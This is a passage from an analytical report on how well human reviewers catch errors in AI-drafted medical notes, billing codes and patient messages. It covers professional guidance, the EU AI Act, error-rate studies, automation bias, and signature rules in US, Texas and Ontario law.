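A hospital can answer this objection only by measuring the errors its reviewers correct and the errors they introduce. But a count of errors treats trivial and dangerous ones alike, and averages can hide poor performance for some patients. *The Responsible Use of AI in Healthcare*, from the Joint Commission and Coalition for Health AI, warns that a tool developed on younger, healthier people may perform worse for older ones. This could affect Mrs. Pruitt, who is 72.

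Under this argument, whoever deploys the AI owes patients a check that could find the harmful errors, which is a narrower duty than having someone sign every output. The duty is strongest where the harm is lasting and the patient can't foresee it. Where measurements show that human review makes the results worse, the same concern for patients counts against that form of review.

### What the professional bodies say

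The professions mostly state their positions using "must" and "should," and they disagree about which to use. IFHIMA's *Ensuring Responsible Use of AI in Healthcare Information Collection and Use* is a May 2025 statement from the international federation of health information associations, which has members in 59 countries. AHIMA's *HHS Health Sector AI RFI* (2026) is a letter to the US health department from an association of people who manage and code health records. The Joint Commission, which accredits US hospitals, issued its guidance in September 2025 with the Coalition for Health AI (CHAI), which develops best practices with hospitals, technology companies and patient advocates.

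| Body | Position on human review | Must or should |
|---|---|---|
| American Medical Association | "Specified qualified human intervention points" in clinical decisions | Must |
| American Medical Association | A human in the loop in medical decision making, with few exceptions | "Generally should" |
| American Medical Association | No AI-generated records on a physician's behalf without "consent and final review" | "Cannot," in effect a must |
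| IFHIMA | Clinicians and records professionals stay active in AI-assisted work | Must |
| IFHIMA | Human review and sign-off of scribe notes | "Critical" |
| Joint Commission and Coalition for Health AI | Monitoring of each tool according to risk; no rule on reviewing each output | Should |
| AHIMA | No mention of human review in the letter | Neither |

The American Medical Association defines a qualified human strictly, as a licensed physician who could provide the same service without the AI. Its rule on records bears most directly on AI scribes. On insurance, it again uses "should", saying that any automated recommendation to deny care should go to a physician of the relevant specialty before the decision becomes final. Henry (2026) writes in *With AI increasingly part of care, transparency and quality are musts*, an article on the association's own site, that the association's human-in-the-loop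 policy ensures that a physician makes the final call. The policy can't ensure this, because it states the association's position and gives it no power over insurers. Delegates at the 2026 meeting Henry covers also called training "highly recommended" before anyone uses AI in the medical record, which is weaker than "should".

IFHIMA goes furthest, urging policymakers to mandate human-in-the-loop safeguards for all AI systems in health care, which would include coding and records software as well as clinical tools. This request implies that current law does not contain such a mandate. In its letter, AHIMA asks for robust regulatory guidelines for clinical and non-clinical AI, but also for enough flexibility for the technology to develop.

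Guidance from the Joint Commission and CHAI explicitly covers documentation, coding, prior authorization and the revenue cycle. They recommend seven elements, including a governance structure, quality monitoring, reporting of safety events and staff training. When they write "must," they are often referring to existing law, such as HIPAA. They advise hospitals to check tools that drive clinical decisions more often than tools that simply help with administrative or documentation tasks, which "can be checked periodically." These checks test how a tool performs, and a hospital could do them without anyone reading a particular note before it takes effect.

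*Joint Commission and CHAI Release Guidance on Responsible Use of AI*, by Yoo, Ratican and colleagues, notes that the guidance is non-binding. The Joint Commission has since launched a voluntary certification program, and CHAI published playbooks with practical steps in May 2026. According to Baker Donelson, the program certifies how an organization governs its AI and does not certify individual products. A hospital could therefore be certified even if some of its doctors sign AI drafts without reading them.

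Some of these positions reflect the interests of the groups that hold them. The American Hospital Association, whose members lose money when insurers refuse coverage, calls it "imperative" that a clinician independently review any recommendation to deny care, whether or not AI produced it. It asks the government for flexibility on AI policy in general, including the tools that hospitals use themselves. Both positions may be right, since a denial can do more harm than a clumsy draft, but insurers could fairly ask why the same strictness shouldn't apply to the codes hospitals put on claims.

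### The EU AI Act

The EU's Artificial Intelligence Act has firmer language on human oversight than any of these documents, but the relevant articles cover only systems the Act classes as high-risk. Article 14 requires providers, the companies that develop a system or market it as their own, to design it so that people can oversee it effectively. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, stay alert to automation bias (the tendency to accept a machine's output and look less hard for contrary evidence), disregard or override an output, and stop the system.

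Article 26 requires deployers, such as a hospital that uses the system, to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Apart from a special rule on biometric identification, neither article requires a person to examine each output before it takes effect, so a supervisor on the loop may be enough for some systems.

Under the EU AI Act, a system can be high-risk in two ways, according to the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026). It can be a regulated product that needs a third-party conformity assessment, or a safety component of such a product. It can also serve one of the sensitive uses listed in Annex III. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can give a final interpretation of the Act.

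An AI scribe that only writes up the visit probably falls outside both categories. If it also offers clinical guidance about the individual patient, it may count as medical device software. Osborne Clarke's *EU draft guidelines sharpen high-risk AI classification for medtech and digital health* (2026) explains that EU law requires an outside body to assess all but the most basic class of medical devices. Such a scribe could therefore well be high-risk. A disclaimer in the terms of service won't keep a product out of the high-risk class if the provider markets it for a high-risk use.

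Billing tools are less likely to count as high-risk under the EU AI Act. The European Commission lists billing controls and claims processing among functions that are not in themselves safety functions, and it doesn't treat purely financial loss as a danger to health or safety. Annex III doesn't list hospital coding either. Article 14's human oversight requirements would therefore probably not apply to software that submits claims without a coder's review.

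Annex III covers AI that assesses risk or sets prices for health insurance, but the European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026) excludes claims management from that entry, even though the outcome may affect what the insured person receives. On this reading, a European version of PxDx at a private insurer could fall outside the oversight rules. But if a public authority used AI to assess eligibility for health care, the system would be high-risk, even if it only made a preliminary assessment and an official made the decision.

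The Commission exempts some supporting tools from the rules for public authorities, and its examples depend partly on human review. Software that summarizes medical reports is exempt if the case handler must review the relevant information in the reports before deciding. Software that summarizes a conversation is exempt if the case handler was present and can check the summary. But adding a reviewer does not exempt a tool that evaluates people. Osborne Clarke stresses that the Act requires oversight of high-risk systems and that this oversight does not remove a system from the high-risk category.

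None of these oversight duties applies yet. They were due to start in August 2026 for Annex III uses and August 2027 for regulated products. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended *Article 113* to postpone them to December 2, 2027 for Annex III uses and August 2, 2028 for regulated products. The regulation entered into force on July 27, 2026, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *EU AI Act Timeline* (2026). The amended text on artificialintelligenceact.eu also allows the EU to limit the oversight requirements for regulated products where sector law protects people equally well.

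The Commission's draft would exempt AI systems already on the market when the high-risk rules take effect, unless their design later changes significantly. Systems meant for public authorities must still comply by August 2, 2030. In the meantime, a European patient who wants a person involved in an automated decision has to rely mainly on the GDPR, which the AI Act leaves in place.

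## Errors in AI drafts and how often reviewers catch them

Laws and professional codes that call for human review assume that reviewers find the errors in an AI's output. Testing that assumption requires knowing how often AI drafts contain errors and the detection rate, which is the share of those errors that a reviewer finds and corrects. Researchers have measured the error rate of AI notes many times, with results ranging from 6% of notes to nearly all of them. They have rarely measured the detection rate for notes, so most of the evidence on it comes from AI-drafted messages to patients and from other medical tasks.

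### Four kinds of error

An omission is a fact that should be in the note but isn't. A fabrication, often called a hallucination, is a statement that nothing in the visit supports. A wrong fact is an error about something that did come up, such as a dose or a date. A misattribution assigns a statement to the wrong person. Mrs. Pruitt's "acute on chronic systolic heart failure" is a wrong fact, because her doctor did say "acute", but about the pneumonia.

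The examples below come from two studies. In *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* (Taylor, Jost and colleagues, 2026), doctors at the University of California, Davis rated AI-drafted notes of their own visits. *One note in three* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) compared notes that three commercial scribes produced from the same set of consultations against the transcripts.

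| Error | Example | Found by | Can a reader spot it on the page? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Omission | The patient talked about weight loss and fatigue, and the draft leaves this out | Taylor and colleagues | Rarely, unless a whole section is empty |
| Fabrication | The patient's answer about allergies is inaudible, and the draft records an aspirin allergy | Fox and colleagues | Only if it clashes with something else in the record |
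| Wrong fact | The draft gives half the dose of paracetamol that the doctor stated | Fox and colleagues | Only if the value looks odd |
| Misattribution | The draft lists a spouse's anxiety medication as the patient's | Taylor and colleagues | Only if it clashes with the patient's medication list |

Someone who was not at the visit could catch some errors. One note in the Fox study recorded a body temperature of 13.7°C, and another named the patient "Gemzar", a brand of chemotherapy. Other errors look normal. One scribe turned Cetraben, a skin cream, into cetirizine, an antihistamine tablet that many patients with itchy skin take. A reader would need to remember the conversation or look up the prescription to know that it was wrong.

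Omissions should be the hardest errors to find. Biro, Handley and colleagues (2025) explain in *Accuracy and Safety of AI-Enabled Scribe Technology* that a doctor has to recall the visit to notice that something is missing, but only has to recognize a false statement on the screen. Recall also becomes harder once the doctor has seen several more patients. AHRQ, the US agency for research on health care quality, adds that clinicians who leave the writing to a scribe may remember less about the patient when they check the draft, because people remember information better when they produce it than when they only read it.

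In the Biro study, omissions were also the most common error. Two commercial AI scribes drafted notes while medical residents read aloud from scripts based on 11 real visits. The residents then checked the 44 drafts and found 127 errors in 31 of them. Omissions made up 83% of one product's errors and 54% of the other's.

### How many notes contain an error

The UC Davis study used notes from real visits. In July and August 2024, 31 doctors who had volunteered for a pilot used an AI scribe for 7,545 notes. The organizers asked each doctor to rate 20 drafts, but most rated fewer. The doctors rated 356 drafts in total, typically about four hours after the visit.

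The doctors reported omissions in 18% of the drafts and fabrications in 11.5%. In another 9.3%, the AI had misattributed something that came up in the visit or included it by mistake. The doctors also scored each error from 0 to 5 for the harm it could do if nobody corrected it. Nineteen drafts (5.3%) had an error scored 4 or 5, meaning a potentially serious or imminent risk. These errors included an instruction to start aspirin for ankle pain, which wasn't the plan, and a statement that the patient had diabetes.

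Fabrications were less common than omissions but more often dangerous. The doctors gave 9 of the 41 fabrications a score of 4 or 5, compared with 7 of the 64 omissions. At the overall rate of 5.3%, a doctor who sees 20 patients a day would get about one draft a day with a potentially serious error.

These figures include only the errors that the doctors noticed. If the draft left something out and the doctor had forgotten it too, the survey recorded no error. The volunteers were also early adopters, and they used a 2024 tool.

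Ontario's tests covered more products but only two conversations. Before it approved 20 scribe vendors, the province's purchasing agency, Supply Ontario, gave all the bidders the same two recordings of simulated visits. Medical professionals then assessed the notes that the vendors sent back. According to the Auditor General of Ontario's *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Ontario Government* (2026), all 20 approved products made errors:

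- Twelve recorded a different drug from the one the doctor prescribed.
- Nine fabricated information, such as a referral for therapy or a statement that there were "no masses found."
- Seventeen missed key details about the patient's mental health in at least one of the tests, and six did so in both.

These are counts of products, so they don't show how often a typical note is wrong. Since every vendor worked from the same recordings, one difficult drug name could explain most of the twelve. But the tests may have made the products look more accurate than they are, because vendors produced the notes without evaluators watching and could have run a recording several times before choosing which result to send. They did have to declare that the notes were unedited. Accuracy counted for only 4% of the possible score, compared with 30% for a vendor's presence in Ontario, and a vendor could win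 approval with a zero for accuracy.

Will Falk, a Toronto consultant who has written on AI in Canadian health care, defended the program in Canadian Healthcare Technology's *Ontario AG finds flaws in AI scribes* (2026). He said that the tests dealt with 2024 tools, that better ones have since appeared, and that "every serious deployment assumes clinician review of AI generated notes." He has a fair point about the tools' age, and the Ontario figures aren't a reliable description of current products. But his argument about review assumes that clinicians catch the errors, which the tests didn't examine. The auditor's remedy, software that makes doctors attest to their review, wouldn't measure how many errors they catch either.

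The notes in the Fox study are newer. The three scribes produced them in June and August 2026 from 142 consultations that the researchers took from public research collections or wrote themselves. None of the consultations involved a real patient. One product wrote each note in two formats, which brought the total to 565 notes.

AI models did most of the checking. One model went through every note twelve times, eleven times for a specific kind of error and once for anything else, and proposed 13,678 candidate errors. It rated 5,898 important enough to keep. Two models from different companies then tried to refute each of these, and a third model settled disagreements. They upheld 618 candidates, which came from 177 notes, or 31.3% of all notes. The scribes had no patient records, which would normally supply the patient's name and sex and the date of the visit. Excluding invented identities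 and dates, the share of notes with an error falls to 24.8%.

The largest group of errors concerned allergies and medication. Another group came from telephone calls. In ten consultations that could not have included a physical examination, two of the three products recorded one anyway. In one call, the clinician said they would normally examine the patient but couldn't, but the note has a physical examination section that describes the patient's rash. Anyone who read the chart later would assume that a clinician had looked at the rash.

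Two clinicians checked samples of the results without knowing which candidates the models had upheld. A physician on the research team agreed that 20 of 21 upheld candidates were errors, and an outside clinician agreed about all 12 in a separate sample. But the clinicians also judged all 13 rejected candidates in the samples to be real errors. It is unclear from the study whether the models were very strict or clinicians tend to agree when someone shows them a possible error.

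The lead author, Sebastian Fox, works at Composo, which carried out the study. He and his coauthors build AI evaluation tools commercially, so they stand to gain if hospitals decide they need better measurements. The team used none of its commercial products to produce the figures, and published its prompts, findings and code so others can repeat the count. It did not name the three scribes or release their notes, so outsiders can't check the figures for each product.

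### How the reviewer's instructions change the error rate

In the main part of the Fox study, the researchers instructed the AI reviewers to reject a candidate error if they had any defensible reason to do so. They then had one of the models review the 1,295 candidate errors from about a fifth of the notes again, under a more lenient instruction. This told it to keep anything that a reasonable reviewer would want to correct before the note entered the record, even if the point was minor or arguable. The model, notes, transcripts and settings stayed the same.

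| | Strict instruction | Lenient instruction |
|---|---|---|
| Candidate errors upheld | 9.3% | 79.0% |
| Notes with at least one error | 27.8% | 96.5% |

Neither column gives the true error rate, because the two instructions set different standards for upholding an error. For example, if a scribe puts a fact under the wrong heading, a strict reviewer can argue that the note still contains it, while a lenient reviewer would want to move it. In the sample, the strict panel of models upheld 4.3% of candidate errors of this kind, and the lenient reviewer upheld 88.5%.

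The wrong phrase in Mrs. Pruitt's note would probably count as an error under either instruction, since it contradicts what the doctor said about an important diagnosis. But suppose her doctor also said aloud that her ankles weren't swollen, and the draft left that out. A strict reviewer might dismiss this as a minor detail, but it is one of the facts a later reader could have used to tell that her heart failure had not flared up.

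The results also depended on which model did the review. A model from another company, given the same strict instruction, found errors in 54.8% of the notes, about twice as many as the first model.

An error rate means little unless readers know how the errors were counted. Two vendors could report errors in 28% and 97% of their notes even if the notes were equally accurate, because they counted errors differently. A hospital that wants to compare AI scribes needs the same reviewers to apply the same instructions to notes from the same visits.

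Error rates must also be in the same unit to be compared. Fox and colleagues cite a large study, by researchers linked to a vendor, in which doctors found fabrications in 1.47% of the sentences in AI-written notes. The 11.5% figure from UC Davis is a share of notes, not sentences. If a note has 20 sentences and each has an independent 1.47% chance of containing a fabrication, the chance that the note contains at least one is 1 − (1 − 0.0147)^20, or about 26%.

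The choice of unit also explains part of the disagreement between studies about omissions. Omissions made up 54% to 86% of all errors in three earlier audits but only 23.1% in the Fox study. However, the Fox study found omissions in 15.4% of notes, close to the 18% at UC Davis. This match may be partly luck, because the two studies used very different methods.

### AI notes compared with human notes

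Doctors also make mistakes in their own notes, so an AI error rate means more when compared with a human one. UW Medicine's *AI scribe tools produce lower quality medical notes compared to human clinicians* (2026) describes a study for the Veterans Health Administration by Ashok Reddy of the University of Washington and colleagues. Eleven AI scribes and 18 human clinicians, including physicians, pharmacists and nurses, wrote notes from recordings of five simulated primary care visits. Thirty raters, who didn't know which notes came from AI, scored all the notes on ten aspects of quality, for a maximum of 50 points.

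The human notes scored higher for all five visits. The gap was widest for a patient with acute low back pain, for whom human notes averaged 43.8 points and AI notes 20.3 (HealthDay, 2026). Across all the visits, the AI notes trailed the human notes most on thoroughness, which fits the finding in other studies that AI scribes often leave things out.

Some features of the study probably worked against the AI. The Hospitalist reports that the gaps were wider for recordings with background noise or speech through a mask. The human note-takers also had no clinic to run, and a doctor with patients waiting might write a worse note. The score measures overall quality and doesn't count errors, and raters can disagree widely about it. Fox and colleagues cite an older study of 220 emergency department notes in which two ratings of the same note had a correlation of only 0.07. The Reddy study had six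 raters for each note, which should reduce this problem, and random disagreement is unlikely to explain a gap of more than 23 points.

Human notes are often incomplete too. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, used AI to compare 98 clinician-written notes from two public research collections with transcripts of the visits. Every note had at least one important discrepancy, and missing facts were the most common kind overall. A full transcript is a demanding standard, since a good note can leave out much of what people said. In a scribe vendor's test of its own product, reviewers found fabrications in 31% of the AI notes and 20% of the physicians' notes for the same visits. The evidence so far favors human notes, but they also contain errors, so an error-free human note is the wrong baseline for judging AI drafts.

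These comparisons also leave out AI drafts that clinicians have edited, which are the notes that matter most to patients. Taylor Anderson of Oregon Health & Science University, who led an earlier audit of five scribes, told a reporter that no current research examines "the postediting note that would actually go into the chart."

### How many errors reviewers catch

Researchers can measure a detection rate only if they know which errors a draft contains before review. The simplest way to know is to plant the errors themselves. Joshua Biro, the lead author of the 2025 scribe study, and another group of colleagues planted errors in AI-drafted replies to patients' messages that same year. PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* summarizes the experiment.

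In a simulation, 20 primary care physicians from 13 clinics in the Baltimore and Washington area each received 18 patient messages with AI-drafted replies, which they could edit before sending. Four of the 18 drafts contained errors, either false statements or harmful omissions. The researchers checked whether the physicians' edits removed these errors.

On average, the 20 physicians missed the errors in two thirds of the four faulty drafts. At least 13 missed each error, and only one physician addressed all four. Yet 90% of the physicians agreed that the drafts were trustworthy, and 75% agreed that they were safe to use.

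Physicians sent 35% to 45% of the faulty drafts unedited, according to epocrates, a medical reference service. They missed the errors in about 67% of the faulty drafts overall, so they must have edited roughly a quarter of them without correcting the error.

Fox and colleagues note that the physicians caught omissions about as often as factual errors. This is evidence against the idea that omissions are harder for people to find, though AI checkers did much worse on omissions in the paper's tests. But messages may be a special case, because a physician can reread the patient's question while checking the reply, whereas a doctor checking a note usually has to compare it with a conversation that has ended.

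The experiment was small, with one health system and four faulty drafts. The physicians may have been less careful than usual because no real patient was at risk, though knowing they were in a study may have made them more careful. Most of these physicians missed most of the errors, but two thirds is a rough estimate even for messages and may not hold for notes.

Clinicians may not use the drafts at all. *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025) followed 75 health professionals at a large New York City health system and found that they used 19.4% of the AI-drafted replies. This doesn't show that they spotted errors in the rest, because the software drafted a reply to every message, including the 80% that nobody answered.

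For notes, the closest figure to a detection rate comes from a study by another scribe vendor, which Fox and colleagues cite. Clinicians unaided by software found errors in 6.2% of the vendor's AI notes, while an automated reviewer found errors in 24.4% of the same notes. If the automated reviewer was always right, the clinicians missed about three quarters of the faulty notes. But some of its findings may have been false alarms, or points that the clinicians noticed but considered too small to report.

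The UC Davis figures may also be too low, because the doctors there had no help finding errors. They found potentially serious errors in 5.3% of the drafts. If they noticed only a third of such errors, like the physicians in the message experiment, about 16% of the drafts contained one. They may well have done better, since the survey asked them to look for particular kinds of error. Nobody compared their ratings with recordings of the visits, so the true figure is unknown.

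### What edits reveal about review

Hospitals can count edits much more easily than they can plant errors. At UC Davis, the vendor supplied edit data for 960 notes. Doctors changed a median of 9% of the words and left 143 notes (14.9%) unedited. One doctor changed an average of 1.9% of the words, and another changed 69.3%.

A commentary in Medical Economics (2026) links the unedited notes to the temptation to stop checking a tool that is nearly always right, which may explain some of them. But an unedited note does not prove that nobody read it, because a doctor who reads a correct draft in full has nothing to change. Doctors in the same pilot reported no problems in 68% of the drafts they rated, yet only 14.9% of the notes went unedited, so they seem to have made edits for reasons other than correcting errors.

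The number of serious errors in the 143 unedited notes is unknown. If such errors were as common there as in the rated drafts, seven or eight of the notes went into patients' charts with a serious error. But doctors may have left these notes unedited because they were good, in which case the number could be zero.

Heavy editing doesn't prove that a clinician checked the draft carefully. *Examine Clinicians' Modification of Hedging Language in Ambient AI Documentation* (Zhou, Guo and colleagues, 2026) compared AI drafts with the final versions of 62,811 note sections from University of California clinics. Clinicians deleted about 216,000 sentences, reworded 53,000 and added 166,000. When they reworded the AI's text, they were more likely to add an expression of uncertainty than to remove one. The most common substitution was replacing "likely" with "possibly".

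Some of these edits probably correct real errors. If a doctor said that a patient might have pneumonia and the draft states that she has it, adding "possible" corrects the draft. But other edits may reflect the doctor's usual style or a wish for legal protection if the diagnosis is wrong. A count of changed words does not distinguish between these kinds of edits. It would also include changes by a physician who polished the wording of a message but sent it without fixing the error.

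Edit rates can still help a hospital track a doctor over time. If a doctor who used to change 10% of the words now changes 1%, the scribe may have improved or the doctor may have stopped reading the drafts, and the hospital can find out which. Taylor and colleagues recommend watching for such trends. How long a note is open on the screen would be more direct evidence of whether the doctor read it.

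### Automation bias

Reviewers can miss errors even when they have the time and information to find them. One reason is automation bias, or trusting a machine's output too readily. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of research on AI and clinical reasoning, describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms. Each mammogram came with a suggested rating that the radiologists believed was from a new AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build their trust in the system, but 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong.

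| Radiologists' experience | Mammograms rated correctly when the suggestion was right | When the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The radiologists could check each suggestion against the mammogram on the screen, but even the most experienced group got more than half of the cases wrong when the suggestion was wrong. The AI was simulated, and 30% of its suggestions in the main part of the experiment were wrong, which is probably more than a hospital would tolerate in a real product. A lower error rate could make people trust the AI even more, though the experiment didn't test this.

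Studies of other tasks have had similar results. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review on medical education, describes a simulation in which incorrect AI advice made 223 health professionals less accurate than usual. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* cites a randomized trial in which physicians who used a language model for diagnosis showed automation bias even when the model was wrong.

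These experiments are about diagnosis, which is a different task from checking a note. An AI scribe describes a conversation that the doctor took part in, rather than giving an opinion on an image or a case, so the doctor can compare the note with their own memory. That could weaken automation bias. But the scribe's fluent prose could strengthen it, because a confident sentence may seem more reliable than it is. The studies covered in *Augmentation or erosion?* did not directly test the effect of fluent prose. Maxim Topaz, a researcher at Columbia University School of Nursing, told the reporter who interviewed Anderson that language models often fill gaps with plausible wording, which can hide an omission because the note still reads well.

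Researchers could settle much of this by giving clinicians notes with known errors, letting them work at their normal speed and counting what they correct. Fox and colleagues call such a study the obvious next step and say that their own work didn't measure what signing clinicians catch.

The evidence is even less direct for people who check AI-written discharge summaries or suggested billing codes. In the studies covered by the medical education review, people deferred to AI more as its output became harder to verify, and this may also be true of these reviewers. AI explanations don't reliably help, and they sometimes increase trust in a wrong answer. Mrs. Pruitt's coder could match I50.23 to the signed note in a few seconds, but checking the diagnosis itself would have required going through four days of weights and drug orders. If coders behave like the people in those studies, they will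 trust the software most on the longest and most complicated charts.

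## Signing a note that AI drafted

A doctor who misses an error in an AI draft usually signs the note, which makes the draft part of the patient's record. The rule that requires the signature determines what the doctor attests to by signing, and many of these rules date from a time when people wrote the notes.

By authenticating Mrs. Pruitt's admission note, her doctor took responsibility for sentences that a language model had written. An attestation would have gone further, because in it the signer explicitly states that they have reviewed the content and found it accurate. A doctor can therefore authenticate a note that someone else wrote, and can sign a note without attesting to it.

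Older rules for human scribes required notes to show who wrote them. Guidance from CGS Medicare (2012), a company that processes Medicare claims, required the scribe's role and signature to be distinguishable from the physician's. A note might carry the line "Scribed for Dr. X" with the scribe's name and title, and the physician authenticated it separately. Medicare no longer requires the scribe to sign, so a later reader may see only the physician's name under text the physician did not write.

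### What federal rules require of the signer

Federal rules clearly require a signature, but for AI drafts they mostly just imply that the signer has read the note.

Hospitals that take part in Medicare must meet federal standards called conditions of participation. One of these, *42 CFR 482.24*, requires the medical record to "support the diagnosis." Each entry must be legible, complete, dated, timed and authenticated by the person responsible for providing or evaluating the service it describes, but the rule does not explicitly require that person to read the entry first.

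*Revised Appendix A, "Interpretive Guidelines for Hospitals"* (2009), the instructions for hospital inspectors from the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), which runs Medicare, comes closer to requiring doctors to read what they sign. Each hospital must have a method that requires authors to take "a specific action to verify" that an entry is theirs or their responsibility, "and that the entry is accurate." A doctor can't honestly verify an entry's accuracy without reading it.

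CMS also bars practitioners from authenticating entries they cannot review, for example because nobody has transcribed them yet. A hospital may not treat silence as approval either, so it could not set its AI scribe to finalize every draft that a doctor hasn't objected to within two days. CMS revised many other parts of the manual in *Technical Corrections to the State Operations Manual (SOM) Appendix A* (2026) but did not change this passage.

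The ban on signing an entry that the doctor can't review probably doesn't cover a note when the vendor has deleted the recording. CMS's examples are an entry that doesn't exist yet and one that the computer can't display. A doctor with the draft on the screen can review it in that sense, even if nothing is left to compare it with.

Inspectors are also unlikely to notice that a note was signed unread. They take a sample of records, look for the right person's signature and check that it came after the entry, so a doctor who opens a draft and signs it three seconds later would pass. Because each signature needs its own date and time, a hospital could see from the timestamps that someone had signed fifty notes in ten minutes, but the instructions don't tell inspectors to look for this.

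Medicare has separate rules for the contractors who review claims for payment. Under CMS's *Medical Review Policies for Signature Requirements* (2024), a physician who signs a scribe's note "affirms the note adequately documents the care provided." That passage was written with human scribes in mind, but a July 2025 CMS fact sheet requires a clinician's signature on records that AI or dictation software has transcribed, according to *CMS Clarifies Medicare Signature Requirements* from LeadingAge, an association of nonprofit providers of aging services.

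In other situations, CMS is more explicit that physicians must read what they sign. In the previous edition of the fact sheet, *Complying with Medicare Signature Requirements* (2024), CMS tells physicians who rely on a medical student's note to "review and verify" it, but tells those who use a scribe only to "sign the entry." Physicians who can't sign by hand because of a disability may use a rubber stamp, and by stamping a document they certify that they have reviewed it. CMS probably didn't mean to hold AI drafts to a lower standard than students' notes, but its wording can be interpreted that way.

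A hospital can sometimes be paid despite a defective signature. CMS tells its reviewers to disregard a missing signature if no rule requires one and nobody doubts who made the entry. It also reminds them that conditions of participation "are not conditions of payment," so a breach of the hospital signature rule is not in itself a reason to deny a claim.

If a required signature is missing, the entry's author can often send an attestation statement later. CMS offers optional wording in which the author declares the information "true, accurate and complete to the best of my knowledge" and accepts possible civil or criminal liability for falsehoods. A colleague can't sign the statement for the author. The wording refers to "notations that I made," which is an awkward description of text that a language model composed. Because the statement can come months after the visit, it doesn't show that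 anyone checked the note before other clinicians relied on it.

### Texas Senate Bill 1188

Senator Lois Kolkhorst's original bill, *S.B. No. 1188*, would have required Texas doctors to read every AI draft, because it covered AI used for any purpose. The version that took effect on September 1, 2025, the Texas Legislature's *S.B. No. 1188*, is narrower.

| | Bill as introduced | Law as enacted |
|---|---|---|
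| Uses of AI covered | "Diagnostic or other purposes" | "Diagnostic purposes" |
| What the practitioner reviews | All information obtained through AI | All records created with AI |
| Standard of review | Accuracy for that patient | Texas Medical Board's standards for medical records |
| Deadline | Before the information enters the record | None stated |
| Telling patients about the AI | Not required | Required |
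| Discipline by a licensing agency | Possible after one violation | Possible after three violations |
| Other penalties | Loss of Medicaid payments | Court orders and civil penalties |

Section 183.005 of the enacted law allows a health care practitioner to use AI for diagnostic purposes if the practitioner acts within the scope of their license, no other law forbids the use, and the practitioner reviews "all records created with artificial intelligence" in line with the Medical Board's standards. The Texas Legislature added these conditions through a House floor amendment that changed "who uses" to "may use," which turned a duty to review into a condition for using AI. The amendment did not change the phrase about purposes, so the words "or other" must have been removed from it at another stage.

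It is unclear whether the section applies to an AI scribe that writes up the conversation but offers no clinical suggestions. Baker Donelson summarizes Texas law as requiring practitioners to review records created by AI, but leaves out the limit to diagnostic purposes. *Physicians Must Disclose AI Use Alongside Existing HIPAA Requirements, Per State Laws* (Pierce, 2025), an article for the Texas Medical Association, includes that limit.

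The best argument for covering scribes comes from the phrase "all records created with artificial intelligence." Scribes write records, whereas a tool that suggests a diagnosis may not create any. The law also states that diagnostic purposes include recommendations on a diagnosis or treatment, which implies that they include other things too. A clinical note normally contains a diagnosis, and other clinicians will rely on it when they treat the patient. If the aim was to keep AI errors out of that diagnosis, leaving out the software that writes it down would be strange.

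However, the review condition applies only to a practitioner who uses AI for diagnostic purposes. A doctor who makes the diagnosis and lets software write it down is using the software for documentation. Legislators had a version of the bill that covered "other purposes" but passed one that did not, so a court could reasonably infer that they meant to exclude uses such as transcription.

The narrower reading seems more likely to be right, but it may protect few doctors, because many AI scribes now do more than write notes. A technology scan by ASPE, the US health department's policy office, found that some tools search the patient's chart history for potential diagnoses and suggest medication orders. A doctor who uses those features for a patient is much closer to using AI for diagnostic purposes. If that use counts as diagnostic, the condition extends to "all records," so it might also cover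 the plain notes that the same tool drafts. The same could apply to a doctor who uses a separate diagnostic program alongside a scribe that only writes notes.

Mrs. Pruitt's note shows how hard the line is to apply. If her hospital were in Texas, her doctor could argue that the scribe was used only to take notes. Yet the scribe put a diagnosis in her chart that no clinician had made. The law refers to the purpose of the use, not its effect, so her doctor would probably have the better argument, even though this is the kind of error that a review is supposed to catch.

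The penalties apply to the whole act, including its rules on where providers store records and on parents' access to their children's records. The attorney general can seek up to $5,000 for each negligent violation in a year and up to $25,000 for each knowing or intentional one. The maximum rises to $250,000 if a provider knowingly or intentionally used protected health information for financial gain. After three violations, a regulator can suspend or revoke a license. No provision of the act lets patients sue.

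It also leaves unclear whether each unread note is a separate violation. If so, a doctor who negligently signs fifty unread notes in an evening could face up to $250,000 in penalties, and would reach the threshold for discipline by the third note. The review condition names the practitioner and not the hospital, although the hospital decides how many patients the practitioner sees.

A second Texas law, House Bill 149, took effect on January 1, 2026. Pierce explains that it requires health care providers to tell patients in writing when they interact with an AI system. A doctor could meet this disclosure requirement without reading any AI drafts.

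### Ontario and England

Ontario did not require doctors to confirm that they had read an AI draft. OntarioMD, an organization that helps doctors use digital tools, issued guidelines on checking the notes, but the province's approved AI scribes did not have to include a sign-off step. The Auditor General of Ontario recommended that Supply Ontario require vendors to add a step in which users confirm their review. Supply Ontario agreed, but committed only to working with vendors to determine whether mandatory confirmation is feasible in future purchases. Even a mandatory step would not cover every doctor, because health care providers in Ontario may buy scribes that are not on the approved list.

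The timing of the attestation matters as much as its wording. The C.D. Howe Institute's *Scaling Up* (2026) describes a June 2026 meeting at which the auditor general, Shelley Spence, presented the recommendation as a requirement to confirm review before a note becomes final. That is the right time for human review, because an attestation that doctors could complete at the end of the month would serve mainly to assign blame.

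Canadian figures suggest that doctors would have time to read the notes they sign. A national program offered funded scribe licenses to as many as 10,000 primary care clinicians, who used them in about 1.2 million patient encounters a month, according to the C.D. Howe Institute. If every license was in use, each clinician had about 120 of these encounters a month. Reading all the notes would take each clinician two hours a month at one minute a note, or six hours at three minutes. Participants at the meeting spoke of saving several hours a week. In primary care, at least, careful reading would therefore use only part of the time that scribes are supposed to save, though a doctor might have been counting on that time to see more patients.

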